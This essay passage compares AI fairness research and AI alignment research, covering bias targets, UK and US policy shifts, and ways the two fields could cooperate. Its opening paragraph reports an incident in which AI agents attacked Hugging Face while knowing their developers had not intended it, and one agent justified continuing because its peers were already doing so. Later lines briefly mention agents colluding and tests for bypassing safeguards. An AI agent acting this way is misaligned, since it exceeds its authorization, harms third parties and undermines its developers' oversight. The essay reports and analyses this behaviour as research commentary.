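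The claim that loss of control is merely speculative has become harder to defend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents recognized that their developers had not intended the attack, and one reasoned that they should continue because its peers were already doing it. The incident shows that agents acting against their developers' intentions are a present problem too, although it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

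A different fear is that fairness research will lose its politics if it is treated as part of alignment. Suppose applicants for a retail job object to playing computer games to get an interview. If the vendor attributes the complaint to a misaligned model, it can retrain the scoring system without addressing whether employers should require such games at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of this kind of co-optation, in which people invoke another community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. They also warn that researchers may reinvent another field's ideas without learning from it or citing it.

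Some evidence supports the concern. The literature map described earlier includes 45 papers that treat alignment as measuring and reducing bias, often without stating the moral basis for their targets. Großmann uses an early attempt to remove gender bias from word embeddings to show why the choice of target matters. The researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women. Most people would probably agree with both decisions, but someone had to judge which association was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning, and calling the result "aligned" would hide that judgment.

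Großmann adds that if people infer misalignment from any harmful result, the term becomes an untestable explanation for any failure. He proposes setting the target in advance, which would also reduce the danger of absorption, provided researchers say who chose the target and whom they consulted. The retail applicants could then see that nobody had asked whether to use the games.

Alignment researchers, in turn, object that calls for justice or inclusion may be morally sound but rarely specify what an engineer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is a fair criticism of some recommendations, but many structural remedies are specific. For example, a police department can divide recorded crimes by hours of patrol, and a vendor can report selection rates for each job separately. These remedies don't look like engineering because they are instructions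 for institutions. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty, since "what the relevant people want" is no easier to write as an objective than "justice".

### Where institutions have drawn the line

Roytburg and Miller blame the division for one-sided policy advice. They write that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, citing the first *International AI Safety Report* as an example. They are wrong about that edition, which devotes about eight pages to bias and ten to loss of control. It also defines misalignment broadly enough to include conflict with the values of particular communities or of society, so a discriminatory hiring model could count as misaligned.

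The 2025 edition nevertheless treated bias and loss of control as separate malfunctions, without arguing that they share a cause. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, this is closer to coexistence than to bridging. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They named a United Nations scientific panel as one of the bodies that would consider such broader concerns. Fairness and alignment researchers still both contributed to the 2026 edition. Kasirzadeh and Casper belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

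The British government separated bias from AI security more sharply on February 14, 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Ten days later Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department were addressing bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination that combines technical and social methods.

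The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI. It is less clear how much the AI Security Institute's practice changed. Kyle said that its work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In his letter, Kyle cited the 2025 safety report to support keeping possible danger from the models themselves among the institute's concerns. That report discussed both bias and loss of control, but the institute would study only loss of control.

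The US government changed what it meant by bias. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023. According to AGORA's summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, trustworthy AI had to be safe, secure and fair, "with managed harmful bias". In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change. A notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) says a revision is in progress.

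On the same day in July, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models built on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It describes DEI as a destructive ideology that includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, but also "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". The think tank Brookings contrasts the policy with the previous administration's emphasis on protecting people from unlawful discrimination by AI.

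In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. In guidance issued by May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must include the principles in all new orders for language models. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem, the vendor must pay to shut the model down.

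This is partly the backlash that Christiano predicted. One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, as Google's Gemini did. But the order targets ideas from fairness research and never mentions alignment. Some alignment researchers may conclude that they were wise to stay separate from fairness research, while fairness researchers may conclude that their work needs allies, as Casper argued.

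Tests for discrimination remain relevant under the order. In the hiring experiments, most current models favored women and Black applicants over otherwise identical men and white applicants. An official enforcing the order and a fairness researcher could both use a test that changes only the applicant's name. They might disagree about whether to correct the result. They might also disagree about who is at fault, because the neutrality rule forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding ideological judgments and might not cover unintended bias.

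The order could also produce useful evidence, because it allows vendors to show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications and evaluations. If those disclosures included how developers want a model to treat social groups, researchers could more easily tell whether a model's preference for women was deliberate. But ideological neutrality is a contested target. A model that describes the pay gap between men and women has to choose which causes to mention, and critics may see any choice as political.

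### What each view offers as a basis for cooperation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields cooperate on shared problems without first merging their communities or philosophies. A researcher who thinks extinction unlikely can still help test whether a model's written reasoning omits the real cause of its decision. Researchers who study discrimination can use that test to audit the model, and those worried about dangerous agents can use it to check whether monitoring the model's reasoning is reliable.

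The alignment view is most useful for this kind of experiment because it focuses on objectives, training and hidden causes that both groups can measure. Among the 163 papers not classed as disengagement, about three-quarters in each field raised questions about what safety claims and evaluations can establish. Agreeing on how to test models would therefore be a practical first step. But experiments on models offer little opportunity to argue that an employer should not use the model at all.

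The data view supports keeping better records of what models learn from. Ethics researchers want to know where training data came from so they can hold someone responsible for it, and safety researchers want to know what a model has memorized and how it will generalize. The same records would serve both purposes. For example, researchers could find the shortage of texts advocating equality for disabled people only because one family of models had fully open training data. But records alone will not reveal a failure that arises from the objective, such as the stereotypes models formed in the hiring game.

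The deployment view has the most to offer on law and oversight, where the groups have cooperated unevenly. Of the 38 bridging papers from safety research, 13 discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with one of the 21 from ethics research. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengagement category consider whether many AI systems that are safe individually might fail together. Fairness researchers already have relevant evidence in the pymetrics records, where some applicants were not recommended for any job they sought. Some ethics researchers also warn that agents built from the same components might share a weakness, while safety researchers study how agents might collude.

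Roytburg and Miller propose conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. They note that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded to unite the subjects, tends to sort papers into separate tracks. They also propose joint tests that a model can pass only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats social groups fairly. Such a test should report the two results separately, because in a single average, strong security could offset unfair treatment. If no available message filter met both standards, researchers could measure how much abuse each one let through and how many harmless messages it blocked in each dialect. The people who send and receive those messages should have a say in which filter is used.
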